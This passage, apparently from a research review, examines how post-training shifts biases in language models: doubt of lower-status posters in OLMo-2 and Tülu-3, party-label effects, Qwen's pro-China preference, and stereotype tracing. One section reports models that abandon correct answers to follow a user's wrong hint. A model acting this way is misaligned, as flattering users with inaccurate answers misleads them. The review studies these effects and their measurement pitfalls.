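An increase of 0.021 turns a 50% probability of "False" into 50.8%. AlDahoul and Zaki conclude that only the Tülu-3 recipe creates this doubt. The best evidence is the contrast between Tülu-3 70B and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which share a base model. The contrast with the other companies' models is weaker, since the interval for OLMo-2 easily includes the +0.011 and +0.012 of two models that count as showing no effect. When the job appeared on a profile card, OLMo-2's effect also fell to +0.001, while Tülu-3's grew to +0.032.

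The estimate for OLMo-2 32B shrank from +0.043 on 1,000 claims to +0.033 on 792 new ones and +0.023 in the comparison above, but the effect did not disappear. Estimates often shrink when researchers follow up the most striking of several early results, and the 32B model was the only one of three OLMo-2 sizes to show a raw change. The effect was about as large when measured against accountants and executives as against physicians, so it doesn't merely reflect trust in doctors. Discernment rose in all six families, so the models were not getting worse at the task.

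### What changed inside OLMo-2 32B

To find the mechanism, AlDahoul and Zaki wrote four versions of each account that differed only in the job. Two versions used lower-status jobs, such as line cook and warehouse lead, and two used higher-status jobs, such as accountant and logistics vice-president.

They first checked whether a probe could read the job from the model's internal state just before it answered. The probe could tell lower-status from higher-status jobs almost perfectly in the base model and at every later training stage. It did just as well with star signs, so a probe's ability to read a detail doesn't mean that the detail affects the verdict.

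Next they subtracted the average state for higher-status posters from the average for lower-status ones to get a status direction. Post-training didn't increase its length and only partly changed where it pointed. In the deep layers, the cosine between the base and post-trained versions was 0.69–0.76 (1 means identical directions and about 0 means unrelated ones).

Steering the models by adding this direction in the deep layers pushed the base model's answer towards "true" but the trained model's answer towards "false". In the base model, the status direction also pointed slightly away from the direction for falsehood (a cosine of −0.24), but this relation disappeared after supervised fine-tuning.

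The verdict probabilities changed in the same way. The job gap was −0.009 in the base model, +0.010 after supervised fine-tuning on example conversations and +0.014 in the final model, so about four-fifths of the change happened during supervised fine-tuning. The effect of steering kept growing after that stage, from +0.005 to +0.009 after preference tuning and +0.011 after reinforcement learning.

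AlDahoul and Zaki interpret this as a change in how the model uses the job, not in whether it represents the job. They also point out that adding the status direction shifts the answer by about as much as the job itself does. Part of that match is guaranteed, because the direction is defined as the average difference between the two kinds of poster. The constant readability and the preserved direction better support their interpretation. A stronger test, which they suggest as a next step, would be to remove the direction and see whether the job gap disappears.

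The pattern first appeared in an exploratory run on 400 claims, where the planned test narrowly failed. A repeat of the procedure on 400 new claims, with the layers and predictions fixed in advance, confirmed every prediction. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although the mechanism was examined in only one model.

The effect on true-or-false verdicts was smaller. At each stage, about 2% of the paired posters received different verdicts. These differences favoured lower-status posters by a net 0.9 percentage points in the base model and were balanced in the final model. Training therefore removed this leniency from the verdicts, and the suspicion appears only in the probabilities.

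The cause in the training data is unknown. In the 866,138 conversations used for supervised fine-tuning, lower-status jobs appeared in 0.4% of user messages and professional jobs in 3.1%, and hardly any conversations attributed a claim to someone whose job was named. No single data source paired lower-status jobs with doubtful replies. Only retraining the model with and without particular data could identify the cause.

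### Commercial models and party labels

AlDahoul and Zaki tested seven commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 800 claims, using the same kind of paired accounts. No model reliably rated claims from lower-status posters as more false, and Claude Haiku 4.5 reliably rated them 0.62 points lower on the 100-point falsity scale. The test rules out a large effect, but for some models it can't rule out one as small as OLMo-2's final gap, which is equivalent to about half a percentage point. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, the interval runs from −0.44 to +0.60 points.

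Mistakes about the claims themselves matter far more, since the models' balanced accuracy was only 0.62 to 0.79. The companies don't release their base models, so outsiders can't tell what post-training contributed to either result.

A secondary analysis compared accounts labelled "Proud Democrat" and "Proud Republican" on 552 politically neutral claims. Post-training increased doubt of Republicans relative to Democrats by 0.021 in Llama 3.1 70B and 0.064 in Tülu-3 70B, but decreased it by 0.024 in OLMo-2 32B. In this comparison, the direction of the shift followed the base model rather than the post-training recipe. The largest shift, in Tülu-3, equals about 2.6 percentage points, three times that model's job effect.

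This is still weak evidence about partisan bias. AlDahoul and Zaki give no margins of error for the shifts, and because the claims were chosen to be neutral, the results can't show how a model treats a Republican talking about immigration. In three model families, posts with a Democratic label also got fewer "false" verdicts than posts with no label. Stating any allegiance might have that effect, because an account that discloses more about its owner may look more genuine.

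### Three ways to find a bias that isn't there

Earlier stages of the project produced findings that later tests overturned, and AlDahoul and Zaki describe what went wrong. One problem was rescaling. Post-training had made a 7B model about 2.5 times better at separating true from false, so it seemed natural to expect its job gap to grow 2.5-fold as well and to count only the remainder as new bias. The published figures imply a gap of about −0.039 before post-training and −0.028 after it, a raw change of just +0.011. But the rescaled calculation compared −0.028 with

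2.5 × (−0.039) = −0.097

and so reported an increase in doubt of 0.069. On new claims, even the small raw change disappeared.

Another problem is drift. Post-training changes a model's reactions to all sorts of details, including ones that can't bear on the truth. The reaction to a favourite-colour emoji moved by up to 0.029, more than the job effect itself. AlDahoul and Zaki therefore estimated the typical drift, σ, from twelve comparisons of colours, star signs, seasons and pets, and widened each interval to

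change ± 1.96 × √(standard error² + σ²).

Five of the 11 combinations of model family and size tested failed a basic check but still produced figures that looked like findings. OLMo-2 1B and Tülu-3 8B could barely tell true claims from false ones, OLMo-2 13B didn't react properly to a poster's record of false posts, and Olmo-3.1 32B put at most 3% of its probability on "True" and "False" after training. Gemma 3 27B failed the check on the poster's record in the profile-card version.

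Several experiments in earlier sections lacked these safeguards. The gender study by Chalehchaleh and colleagues did not compare the effect of gender with that of an irrelevant detail, and the Zurich study of nationality did not measure discernment. Checking for valid answers would have excluded Llama 2 70B from the party-label experiment by Jeoung and colleagues.

### Geopolitical preferences

*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared the base and chat versions of seven models with 7–9 billion parameters. Each model read about an incident between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and chose which country had acted more justifiably. The researchers swapped the countries' roles and also asked which had acted less justifiably, to cancel out a habit of choosing the first option or the defender.

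The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 showed no clear preference for or against China, scoring −0.15 on a log-odds scale where 0 is neutral. The chat version scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. The preference extended to invented countries, with the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong ranked highest and the English-sounding Bretherland lowest. Telling the model to be neutral roughly halved the score.

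Six of the seven models moved in the direction expected from their maker's home region. At least six of seven coin tosses would land the same way 12.5% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence. Also, only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China, and 01.AI's Yi, another Chinese model, moved against China.

On the same scale, Qwen's shift is roughly 80 times the job effect in OLMo-2. The task probably explains much of that difference, because it had no right answer to limit how far the model's answers could shift. Without a right answer, a base model that looks neutral may have no preference or may not have understood the question, and Bladon and Bent acknowledge that their method can miss preferences in base models. Adding incidents in which one country was plainly in the wrong would have shown whether the base models could do the task.

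### Following a wrong hint

The same kind of problem led one research team to revise its conclusion within three months. In July 2026, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues published *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, which studied the effect of hints towards a wrong answer, such as "I think the answer is C", in multiple-choice questions. Four of five base models almost never switched to the hinted answer, while their post-trained versions often did. In OLMo-2 7B, the share of correct answers that a hint overturned rose from 5.3% to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning. The team concluded that post-training was largely responsible for the switching.

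*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026), the October follow-up, found that the chat format had distorted the comparison. Most base models rarely answered chat-formatted prompts correctly, so there were few correct answers for a hint to overturn. When the same questions were given as plain text, most base models did follow hints, and post-training made four of six models less likely to follow them.

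The parts of the network that carry the hint's influence were also present before post-training, but post-training changed when they operate and how strongly. Training on about 200 ordinary example conversations, none containing a hint, made a Llama 3.1 8B base model follow hints in chat format as often as one trained on 939,000 examples. The last stage, reinforcement learning, strengthened the effect in 12 of 13 comparisons.

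### Where the studies place the change

*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) found that a preference for harmless options in OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct appeared at preference tuning. A related reasoning model went through the same training stages without acquiring this preference, perhaps because its preference data ranked reasoning instead of an assistant's conduct.

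Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tracked stereotypes in more than 780 checkpoints. They compared the probability a model assigned to sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" with the probability it assigned to the same sentence when "diligent" replaced "lazy". In OLMo 2 1B, the preference for stereotypes arose in the first 7% of pre-training and stayed broadly stable through every later stage.

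| Study | Reaction | Where the change appears |
|---|---|---|
| AlDahoul and Zaki | Doubt of lower-status posters | Mostly supervised fine-tuning, in models trained with Tülu-3 |
| Bladon and Bent | Preference between countries | Post-training, stage unknown |
| Gupta and colleagues | Following a wrong hint | Pre-training; post-training activates and strengthens it |
| *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* | Preference for harmless options | Preference tuning, in one of two recipes |
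| Yahia and colleagues | Stereotyped sentences | Early pre-training |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because Yahia and colleagues measured the probabilities a model assigns to text, while the studies that point to post-training measured its choices and answers. A model can keep an association from pre-training but later use it differently, as OLMo-2 32B did with the poster's job.

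Both studies that compared Tülu-3 with Meta's recipe on the same base model found the Tülu-3 version more reactive. At 8 billion parameters, a wrong hint raised the probability of the hinted answer by 15 to 16 percentage points more in the Tülu-3 version than in Meta's. Tülu-3 might make models more responsive to their prompts in general, and the job effect might be one example of this. But in OLMo-2, post-training reversed the base model's leniency towards line cooks, whereas greater responsiveness alone would have increased it.
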